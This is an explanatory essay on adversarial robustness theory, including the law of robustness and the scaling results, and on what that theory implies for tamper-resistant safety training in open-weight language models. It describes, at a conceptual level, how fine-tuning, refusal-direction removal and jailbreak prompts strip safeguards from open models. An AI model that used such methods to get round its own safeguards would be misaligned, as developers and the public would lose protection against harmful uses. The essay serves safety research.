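# Lessons from image-classifier robustness for tamper-resistant AI safety

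## Adversarial examples, tampering and the claim to be tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers noticed around 2013 that image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed categories, are very easy to fool in this way, and have since written thousands of papers on the problem. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a weakness that looks related. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with a copy of a model can cheaply train the refusals away.

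The classifier research seems to imply that a language model's safety training will hold up under attack only if it uses much of the model's capacity and spreads over many of its internal dimensions. This is plausible but, put that way, rather vague. It groups capacity with dimension, though they are different things, and it doesn't separate altering a photograph from altering a model, which are different kinds of attack.

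### One image, and why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda, which the classifier GoogLeNet labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and moved every input value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, but GoogLeNet labeled the new one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

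The attack computes the gradient for every input value, meaning the rate at which the model's error grows as that value changes, and moves the value in whichever direction increases the error. To see why such small steps are enough, consider a single unit that multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and steps of 0.007, the total shifts by about 10.

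Random noise of the same size has little effect, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. Training on random noise also does little to protect against adversarial examples. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training it on randomly perturbed digits left the error rate between 86% and 91%, while training it on adversarial examples reduced the rate to 17.9%.

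### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

That remedy, adversarial training, got its usual mathematical form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ, the adjustable numbers in a model, that make the average loss (a measure of error) small over pictures *x* with correct labels *y*. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

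$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The formula reads from the inside out. For each picture, the attacker picks the change δ, from a set *S* of allowed changes, that makes the loss *L* largest. The trainer then adjusts θ to make this worst loss small on average. The set *S* defines the threat model, which is what an attacker may change and by how much. For small color photographs, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value move by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

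The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside *S* if it has strayed out. Their larger photograph classifier, trained this way, got 87.3% of unaltered test pictures right and 45.8% right under a 20-step attack. The robustness was therefore partial, and the training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, which had been 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training.

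If the worst loss for a picture really is small, no change in *S* will fool the model on it. This guarantee depends on how well the search finds the worst change, and it does not cover changes outside *S*.

### Parameters, activations, directions and slopes

Mądry and colleagues use a two-dimensional picture to explain why a robust classifier might need more parameters. Each input is a pair of numbers, drawn as a red or blue point, and the classifier has to draw a boundary between the two colors. A straight line separates the points easily. But an attacker may move each point anywhere within a square around it, and the line cuts through some of these squares. The part of a square on the wrong side of the line consists of adversarial examples. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend, and it takes more parameters to describe than a straight line, which needs only three (two weights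 and an offset). Capacity here means the number of parameters, written *p*. A model with many more parameters than it needs to fit its training data is overparameterized.

The same sheet can illustrate the Lipschitz constant. The model's output is represented as a height above the paper, positive on the red side, negative on the blue side and zero at the boundary. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere on this surface, and a small constant means a smooth model. If a red point sits at height 1 and the constant is 5, an attacker must move it at least one fifth of a unit to reach the boundary. Conversely, if a red point at height 1 and a blue point at height −1 are one tenth of a unit apart, the slope must be at least 20 somewhere between them, however large the model.

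Parameters stay fixed once training ends, but activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, change with the input. In a layer with two units, the activations for an input are again a point on a sheet. A direction is an arrow on that sheet, and each point lies some distance along it. Removing the direction means sliding every point parallel to the arrow until that distance is zero, so that all the points end up on one line.

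Real layers have thousands of units, so deleting one direction leaves nearly all the information in place, but it can still remove a behavior that depended on that direction alone. The encoding dimension of a behavior is the number of independent directions, in activations or in weights, that carry it. The data dimension, *d*, is the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. For example, a thousand photographs of one lamp on a dimmer switch, taken from a fixed spot, vary only in the lamp's brightness, so their data dimension is 1 no matter how many pixels the camera has.

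### Safety training and open weights

Developers first train a language model to predict text from across the internet, and it learns harmful information in the process. They then give it safety training, which often means further training, called fine-tuning, on harmful prompts paired with refusals, as *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) describes. Developers also use methods that reward the answers people prefer. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argued that the resulting model behaves well in most ordinary situations but still has latent harmful capabilities. If Casper is right, an attacker has little to teach the model and only needs to stop it from refusing.

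How easily someone can do that depends on their access to the model. A customer of a company that keeps its model on its own servers normally sends text and gets text back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters, also called weights, anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can run the same kind of training that taught the model to refuse, but with examples that teach it to comply, and the developer cannot see this happen or take the weights back. They can also run the model without any filters that sit outside it.

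Among the cases collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than 200 dollars of computing. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples to do the same to a model. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards.

Open release has benefits, including independent safety research and less concentration of power. Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate that they trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

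Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concede in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. A defender can only hope to make this laborious. "Robust" therefore means something weaker for tamper resistance than in the min-max formula, where ideally no allowed attack works.

### Three threat models

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the part of the system the attacker alters.

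| | Changed input | Changed activations | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Pixels, or the wording of a prompt | Numbers inside the model while it runs | The stored parameters |
| Usual limit on the attack | A small change per pixel; for prompts, often none on meaning or wording | The size of the change, or the number of directions removed | Training steps, examples or money |
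| Typical attack | Gradient steps on an image; a "jailbreak" prompt | Removing a direction | Fine-tuning |
| Who can carry it out | Anyone who can send the model an input | Anyone who holds the weights | Anyone who holds the weights, and some customers of fine-tuning services |

Classifier research has mostly studied small changes to inputs. The attacker often knows the weights and uses them to compute gradients, but is not allowed to change them. Tampering means changing the activations or the weights themselves. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. It tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, and each model was vulnerable to at least one.

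An image attacker has a limit on distance. A weight attacker has a limit on effort, and the weights may end up anywhere that effort can take them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who can afford something like 500 steps of fine-tuning but not a significant fraction of the computing that built the model, because someone with that much could train an unsafe model from scratch. Their method is adversarial training carried over to weights:

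$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The attack now alters the model's parameters, and the defender wants the altered model to remain safe. The objective averages over a sample of attacks instead of taking the maximum over all of them, so even a perfect solution would guarantee nothing about attacks outside the sample. The retain term keeps the model useful. Without it, the defender could succeed by overwriting the parameters with noise. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness.

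Che and colleagues used attacks on inputs and on weights to try to recover hazardous biology knowledge from 65 versions of a language model trained to suppress it. Casper reported that in 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered more than the best of five prompt attacks. A model that withstands fine-tuning will probably withstand prompt attacks too. The result doesn't suggest that a model that withstands prompt attacks will also withstand fine-tuning, which is what someone would need to infer tamper resistance from robustness to changed inputs.

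### The high-dimension hypothesis

The claim under test can be set out as an argument:

1. Fitting data robustly costs far more capacity than merely fitting it.
2. Ordinary training picks up cheap, brittle cues, and safety training does the same.
3. Defenses that leave such cues in place eventually break.

Therefore robust safety needs high-dimensional, capacity-hungry encodings.

The picture of points and squares makes the first premise intuitive. Mądry and colleagues also found that their smallest networks, when trained against a strong attacker, gave the same answer for every image. A theorem called the law of robustness makes the premise precise by showing that fitting noisy data smoothly takes roughly *d* times as many parameters as fitting it at all.

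The second premise combines findings about image classifiers and language models. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they work well on natural data but can fail elsewhere. Later work traced part of this weakness to brittle features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small change can reverse. In language models, researchers have found that a little fine-tuning undoes safety training, and that removing a single "refusal direction" from a model's activations can stop it refusing. The premise assumes that a refusal direction is the same sort of thing as a brittle feature in an image, which these findings don't establish.

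The evidence for the third premise is a long record of failed defenses. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking defenses, told alignment researchers that about nine thousand papers had brought very limited progress on defending against small changes to images. Tamper resistance has begun similarly. Developers often report that their defenses survive hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. These failures do not by themselves establish that the cause is the one given in the premise.

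The conclusion contains two claims, that robust safety needs many parameters (the capacity version) and that it needs many internal directions (the dimension version). These are different because a model can have many parameters but depend on few directions. For example, the output of a linear classifier with 150,000 weights depends on the input only along the direction of its weight vector, so changes at right angles to that direction have no effect. A language model could likewise have billions of parameters and a refusal behavior that depends on one direction.

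Each version has current supporters or near-supporters. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) is close to the capacity version. Its theory predicts that the largest disturbance a model can withstand grows with the square root of a capacity measure, and tests on 21 language models showed a positive association among the models that could learn from examples in the prompt. However, the disturbances were changes to prompts, and the capacity measure was the width of one internal component times the number of layers, not *p*.

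*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the dimension version. It proposes that refusal should run through several independent pathways so that no single failure disables it. Strictly, this is a proposal for redundancy, which means that several mechanisms can each produce the behavior if the others are gone. A behavior encoded in ten directions has an encoding dimension of ten whether it needs all ten or just one of them. But an attacker can disable it by removing any one direction if it needs all ten, and must remove all ten if any one is enough.

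Stable rank, a common measure of spread, does not show which case holds either. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (its strengths along independent directions) divided by the largest of those squares. Strengths of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02, and three equal strengths give 3. Stable rank measures how evenly strength is distributed across directions, but an attacker cares about what still works after a direction is removed.

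A clean test of the capacity version would vary the number of parameters while holding the data, training and threat model fixed. A test of the dimension version would keep the model's size fixed, change how many directions carry the behavior, and then attack the model again.

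## The law of robustness: what the theorem says and assumes

The first premise, that fitting data robustly takes far more capacity than merely fitting it, rests mainly on a theorem from Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). A model can usually match *n* data points once it has about *n* parameters, just as *n* unknowns are usually enough to solve *n* equations. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain conditions, matching the points smoothly takes about *nd* parameters, where *d* is the data dimension.

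In the theorem's setting, each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers whose length as a vector is about 1, and each label *y* lies between −1 and 1. The labels are partly random, so even the best prediction from *x* has some average squared error, called the noise level σ². Suppose the true labels are +1 and −1, but one recorded label in ten has the wrong sign. The best prediction is then 0.8 times the true label, and σ² is 0.36. A model whose training error is below 0.36 has almost certainly memorized some of the wrong labels.

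The theorem covers a whole family of functions with *p* parameters, for example every setting of one neural network's weights. With high probability over the draw of the data, every function *f* in the family obeys

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here Lip(*f*) is the Lipschitz constant of *f*, ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level, and ≳ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The statement holds for every function in the family at once, so it applies regardless of how someone found the function.

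### A worked example

A model with 10,000 parameters has enough to fit 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. But the square root of *nd*/*p* is then 10, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, the model's output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about 10. With 1,000,000 parameters, this lower bound drops to about 1. Halving the bound takes four times as many parameters.

With a maximum slope of 10, an input with output 1 could be only 0.1 from the decision boundary. A maximum slope of 1 keeps it at least 1 away, which is comparable to the distance between two data points.

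These figures show how the bound scales but are not guarantees. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) worked out all the constants explicitly, without optimizing them. The resulting bound is more than 500 times weaker than the round figures above. It also applies only with more than 20,000 data points, even if the labels are pure noise, the model fits them perfectly and 90% confidence is enough. The law is therefore much better evidence about how smoothness trades off against capacity than about how large a particular model has to be.

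The law began as a conjecture about two-layer networks. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) proposed that such a network with *k* neurons that fits *n* random points must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(*n*/*k*). Each neuron has about *d* weights, so *p* is about *kd* and the two formulas agree. In the example, about 100 neurons could fit the data, but a smooth fit would take about 10,000, one per point.

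Bubeck and colleagues also trained such networks on random data and recorded the steepest slope they found at randomly drawn inputs. When the network had one neuron per data point, this slope stayed roughly constant as *d* grew. When it had only 10*n*/*d* neurons, the slope grew roughly in proportion to √*d*, as the conjecture predicts.

### Why a small model can't memorize noise smoothly

The proof is essentially a counting argument, and it is easiest to follow when every label is a coin flip and the model must match them all.

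It starts from a property of high-dimensional data called isoperimetry. If *f* has Lipschitz constant *L*, then for a random input *x*

$$\Pr\big(\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

where 𝔼*f* is the average output and *c* is a constant that depends on the data distribution. In other words, a smooth function of many independent coordinates is nearly constant. The coordinates push the output in different directions and their effects mostly cancel, like those of random noise in an image.

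With *d* = 100, *c* = 1 and *L* = 1, the chance that the output differs from its average by at least 1 is below 4 in 10²². With *L* = 10, the right-hand side is larger than 1, so the inequality places no limit on that chance.

Suppose we choose one function with *L* = 1 before drawing the data. About half of the 10,000 labels will be +1 and half −1. The function's average output is at least 1 away from at least one of these values, so to match the labels at each of about 5,000 independent points, the function must output a value it almost never takes. The chance of that is roughly 1 in 10 to the power 107,000. In general, the exponent is of order *nd*/*L*².

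A family contains many functions, and one of them might fit the data by chance. By the union bound, the chance that at least one does so is no more than the number of functions times the chance for each. If each parameter had ten possible settings, 10,000 parameters would give 10 to the power 10,000 functions, which is far too few to make a fit likely when the chance for each is 1 in 10 to the power 107,000. A million parameters would give enough functions that the argument no longer rules out a smooth fit. For a family of *N* functions, the logarithm of the chance of success is at most about log *N* − *nd*/*L*², ignoring constants, so the chance is tiny unless *L* is at least about √(*nd*/log *N*).

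The parameters vary continuously, so there are infinitely many functions. But nearby parameter settings produce nearly the same function, so a fine grid of settings can stand in for the whole family. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about *p* times a logarithmic factor. Replacing log *N* with *p* gives the law.

The full proof also covers models that fit the data imperfectly. Bubeck and Sellke split each label into the part that *x* predicts and a noise part *z*. They show that a model's training error can be below the noise level by ε only if its outputs correlate with the noise, with an average *f*(*x*)·*z* over the data of at least ε/4. They then apply the same counting argument to this correlation.

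### A smooth lookup table

The bound is nearly tight, because a simple construction needs only slightly more than *nd* parameters. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, unless there are exponentially many of them. One can therefore place a gentle bump on each training point, with a height equal to the label, that falls to zero before it reaches any other training point. The sum of the bumps matches every label, and its slope does not grow with *n* or *d*. Specifying it takes *d* coordinates and one label per point, or 1,010,000 numbers in the example.

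With fewer parameters, the same construction gives a steeper function. Bubeck and Sellke first project the inputs onto a fixed subspace with *p*/*n* dimensions and then place the bumps there. With 250,000 parameters, the subspace has 25 dimensions. Projecting from 100 dimensions to 25 roughly halves the distances between points, so the bumps must be twice as steep, which matches the formula's √(1,000,000/250,000) = 2. The construction works from roughly *n* parameters (with some logarithmic factors) up to *nd*, so it covers almost the whole trade-off.

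This smooth solution is a lookup table. It stores the training set without learning a rule, and it outputs zero on a new input far from all the bumps.

### What a large, smooth model can still lack

Bubeck and colleagues wrote a lookup table of this kind as a two-layer network:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x-0.9)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero, so neuron *i* outputs zero unless the input is close to training point *x*ᵢ. The network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 on the sphere in any dimension, and it has about *nd* parameters, as the law requires.

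However, the network's last step, like a linear classifier, depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, the direction of the output weights. Someone who could edit the activations could remove this direction and make the output zero for every input. In the terms of the high-dimension hypothesis, the network has a large capacity but an encoding dimension of 1 at its hidden layer. This is consistent with the law's proof, which does not use the number of internal directions.

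The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the weights. In the example, reversing the signs of the 10,000 output weights, about 1% of the parameters, would reverse every answer the network gives on its training data. A modest edit to a function's parameters can ruin it even if it has a small Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore gives some support to the capacity version of the hypothesis, for attacks on inputs, and none to the dimension version.

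Even for inputs, having *nd* parameters is necessary under the theorem's conditions but not sufficient. A family that large contains smooth functions that fit the data and many steep ones, and training may well find a steep one. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which robustness at a given parameter count depended on the architecture. Random-features models, which keep a random first layer and train only the last one, stayed non-robust at every size by the sensitivity measure in that work. Certain models based on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to how very wide networks train, became robust once *p* reached about *nd*.

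### Noise in the labels

The law depends on each of its assumptions, and the one that labels are noisy is probably the easiest to overlook. Suppose every label were the first coordinate of its input. A linear function with *d* weights and a slope of 1 would fit any number of points, although the law's formula would give a minimum slope of √*n*. So memorizing noise smoothly requires the extra factor of *d* in parameters, but learning a simple rule smoothly can take far fewer.

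The amount of noise in real data is partly a matter of interpretation. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabeled. If the labels are +1 and −1 and 3.3% have the wrong sign, σ² is about 0.13. Since ε can't exceed σ², the factor ε/σ in the law is then at most about 0.36, and the formula requires at most about an eighth of *nd* parameters for a slope of 1.

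Bubeck and Sellke suggest a looser reading for real data, in which σ² stands for the difficult part of the problem, such as the errors that reasonably good models still make. This interpretation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it. They believe some version of the law may hold without noise. Proving it would mean studying which functions learning algorithms find, because a family may contain a smooth, accurate function that training never reaches.

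### Isoperimetry and arbitrary data

Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. It also holds on some curved surfaces inside a larger space, where *d* is the dimension of the surface. This is why Bubeck and Sellke's rough estimates for real image collections use an effective dimension far below the number of pixels.

Pictures of cats and pictures of trucks may form separate clusters, and a function can be nearly constant on each cluster while differing a lot between them. The theorem allows such mixtures as long as the number of clusters is small compared with *n*. Peter extends it to data with heavier tails, clusters that concentrate to different degrees, and data points that depend on one another in a chain. The rate √(*nd*/*p*) holds in each case, though some of the extensions need more data or limit the model's capacity relative to the amount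 of data.

Wu and colleagues dropped isoperimetry and assumed only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. They got a weaker bound, of order √(*n*/*p*), because the factor of *d* came from concentration and an arbitrary distribution need not concentrate. In the worked example, 10,000 parameters would then imply a slope of about 1, whereas the original law implies 10.

Wu and colleagues conclude that *p* of order *n* may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. This is only a possibility, because a weaker lower bound doesn't show that any small model achieves the smooth fit. They also describe their bound as tight and as confirming the two-layer conjecture, but both claims put *p* parameters where Bubeck and colleagues had *k* neurons. A two-layer network has about *d* parameters per neuron, so the new bound is weaker than the conjecture by a factor of √*d* for these networks. The result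 does show that the case for *nd* parameters depends on the shape of the data.

Their second bound does not depend on the model's size. Any function that fits bounded data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order *n*^(1/*d*), because points in a limited space get closer together as *n* grows, and noisy labels then force steep changes between neighbors. For 10,000 points this is about 100 in two dimensions, 2.5 in ten and 1.1 in a hundred, again ignoring constants. When data are plentiful and low-dimensional, a model cannot memorize the noise smoothly, however many parameters it has.

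### Very large weights

If parameters could take any value with unlimited precision, the digits of a single parameter could index an enormous catalog of functions. One parameter could then replace millions, and the parameter count would mean little. The law therefore assumes that the weights are at most polynomially large in *n* and *d*, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the bound.

Bubeck and Sellke show that some such limit is unavoidable for networks of three or more layers. They construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter and an activation function too intricate for them to write down explicitly. For up to 2^*d*/100 random points, some setting of that parameter lets the network match at least three quarters of the labels with a Lipschitz constant of order *d*^1.5. If the law applied, the constant would have to grow exponentially with *d*.

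This loophole does not exist for models on real computers. A model that uses 16 bits per parameter has at most 2^(16*p*) possible settings, so log *N* is at most about 11*p* and the count in the proof applies directly.

*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved the original conjecture about two-layer networks for the case of bounded weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved it with no limit on the weights for ReLU and other piecewise-linear units, up to one logarithmic factor.

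Shmalo's proof counts functions, whereas the earlier proofs counted parameter settings. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in the function, an abrupt change of slope along a flat boundary, and kinks on different boundaries can't cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant *L* therefore cannot contain a kink that changes the slope by more than 2*L*, however large the weights that produced it. The general conjecture is still open for smooth activation functions, where this argument fails. The version without the logarithm is also still open.

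### Stopping early, and shrinking a large model

The law applies only when the training error is below the noise level, so developers can avoid it by stopping training before the model starts to memorize. In the example with one wrong label in ten, a model with a training error of 0.36 may have learned the underlying rule and none of the mistakes, and the theorem does not rule out its being both small and smooth.

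Bubeck and Sellke point out this escape and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter. In those experiments, long adversarial training kept improving robustness on the training pictures but eventually reduced it on test pictures, and stopping earlier avoided this decline. Only developers who can tolerate some training errors can use this escape. The law still applies if the model must get every training example right, including the odd ones.

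Distillation does not get around the law either. Training a small network to imitate a large, smooth one does not pass on the smoothness, because the law covers every function that the small network can express, including those that a large teacher helps to find.

A subtler variant is to keep only *s* of the large network's *p* weights and set the rest to zero, since the choice of which weights to keep can store information about the data. Bubeck and Sellke show that this choice improves the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in *p*. The natural logarithm of a trillion is about 28, so the large network would have to be exponentially large for the choice to help much. Kumar, Luo and Sellke later refined the parameter count for such pruned networks. According to Peter, their effective number of parameters includes the information that the pattern of kept weights carries about the data.

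### Classifiers, other losses and new inputs

The original theorem concerns models that output one number and minimize squared error, whereas classifiers usually have one output per category and minimize cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes giving the right category a low probability. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to a broad group of losses that includes both. For all of these losses, the best possible prediction is the average label given the input, so "below the noise level" has a clear meaning that doesn't depend on the model. The paper's general bound shrinks in proportion to the number of outputs, so it is weak for models with very many outputs. For squared error, Peter reduces this factor to the square root of the number of outputs, and removes it entirely if the noise is independent of the input.

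A more serious mismatch is in the Lipschitz constant itself. It measures the steepest slope over all possible inputs, so a single steep spot far from any real picture would make it large. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data while its squared slope, averaged over the inputs, is exponentially small. The constant can also mislead for classifiers, because doubling every score doubles the slope without changing any decision.

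*The Price of Robustness* (Von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by measuring the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It proves that if a classifier fits its training data substantially better than any classifier in its family could fit the whole population, this distance is at most of order √(*p*/(*nd*)), provided that *p* is at least *n* and *d* is large. In the worked example, that is about 0.1 with 10,000 parameters and 1 with a million. The number of parameters required is again about *nd*, but the result now concerns typical inputs, which is much closer to what an attacker exploits. The proof still relies on isoperimetry and on errors that no classifier in the family can avoid.

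None of this yet covers performance on new inputs under attack, known as robust generalization. Bubeck and Sellke left its relation to their law as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step toward it by comparing a model's worst-case error on training data with its worst-case error on fresh data. If the attacker can move inputs by a distance ρ and the model has Lipschitz constant *L* and ordinary training error *R*, the gap between the two is at least

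$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

For a perfect fit to data with one wrong label in ten, and *L*ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35. Most of this gap is noise that no model can predict. But it means that a smooth fit to noisy data can look almost perfectly robust on the training set and be much less accurate on new data, with or without an attacker.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Over all smooth functions, the bound has the same order, *n*^(1/*d*), that Wu and colleagues found. Among functions with a small worst-case error, it also depends on the attacker's distance ρ. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, which More and colleagues note enters only under further assumptions such as isoperimetry. The theory therefore gives fairly firm support for a link between capacity and smooth memorization, but the evidence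 linking capacity to robustness on new inputs is mostly experimental.

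## Whether larger models are more robust in practice

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with an experiment by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training pictures of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of increasing size and measured robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then rose slowly to about 95% at around 3 million.

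The law's prediction depends on the data dimension *d*. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but published estimates of their effective dimension are only slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke allowed for values from 15 to 150, which puts *nd* at roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. That range is somewhat high, but it overlaps with the 200,000 to 3 million parameters of the networks that did well. The older rule of thumb, one parameter per data point, gives 60,000.

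The match is loose. The jump at 200,000 parameters is proportionally closer to the rule of thumb's 60,000 than to the law's 1 million, so the law fits better than the rule of thumb only for the slow improvement that came later. The jump may not have much to do with smoothness either. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks failed to learn anything under attack and named the same digit for every picture, which scores about 10%. The law predicts a gradual change, in which doubling the parameters lowers the minimum slope by about 30%, and doesn't predict the size at which such failures stop.

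Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison highly speculative. The experiment limited the change to each pixel, while the theorem is about the total distance moved. The comparison also relies on their looser interpretation of label noise.

### The ImageNet prediction

They applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labeled photographs with roughly 200,000 input values each. Assuming an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of input values, they predicted that a good robust model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion, so they may simply have been too small to perform well.

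*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In its tables as of May 2026, the best ImageNet network, a Swin-L with about 197 million parameters, classifies 59.68% of test images correctly when an attacker can change each input value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% on the same test with a network of 1.01 billion parameters that is not in the tables.

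The best robust networks are therefore still about ten times smaller than the low end of the prediction, and they fail on roughly three or four pictures in ten. This fits the prediction but only weakly confirms it, because the predicted size depends so much on the assumptions. Robust ImageNet networks usually train on ImageNet-1K, a subset with 1.28 million pictures. Setting *n* to that number lowers the prediction to between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40. Using both figures gives 51 million parameters, about a quarter of the size of Swin-L. They warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, but a prediction ranging from 51 million to 100 billion parameters can't settle whether current networks are too small.

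The billion-parameter network trained on about 1.3 billion pictures, a thousand times as many as ImageNet-1K contains, so *nd* rose a thousandfold while *p* rose only fivefold. Relative to *nd*, the network is about 200 times smaller than Swin-L, yet more robust. This doesn't contradict the law, which covers only models whose training error is below the noise level. The network saw each picture about four times, so it probably memorized few of them.

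### Parameters, data and compute

Wang and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of data, partly independently of each other. They trained Vision Transformers, a type of image network, in three sizes (base, large and huge) and tested them with a 20-step attack. The models in the first six runs in the table were trained on labeled images with the same recipe, apart from small differences in image resolution and the strength of the training attack. The models in the last two runs were trained mainly on captioned web images with a different training objective, so their higher scores can't be attributed to model size and the amount of data alone.

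| Model | Different pictures available | Pictures processed in the main training stage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.28 million | 256 million | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.28 million | 256 million | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.28 million | 256 million | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 256 million | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million | 789 million | 58.3% |
| Huge | 13 million | 789 million | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
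| Huge | 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

With 1.28 million images, moving from the large model to the huge one more than tripled the compute and added 0.2 percentage points. The same move added 2.2 points with 13 million images and longer training. More varied data helped even without longer training, with the large model gaining 1.4 points when it could draw on 13 million images.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula to this kind of trade-off. They used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny color photographs in ten categories, with an attacker who can move each value by up to 8. They adversarially trained eight network sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures from image generators of varying quality. With few exceptions a network saw each picture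 only once, so longer training always meant new data. For *p* parameters and *n* pictures of ideal quality, they modeled the test loss, which combines ordinary and attacked performance, as

$$L(p,n)=\frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}}+E$$

where the fit determines *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β. Adding parameters shrinks only the first term. However large the model, its loss stays above *B*/*n*^β + *E*, and lower-quality pictures raise this floor. Under the fitted formula, the best use of extra computing is to increase parameters and pictures at about the same rate, so four times the computing pays for roughly twice as much of each.

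By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Their best network used more compute and reached 73.71%, and RobustBench still ranked it first in April 2026.

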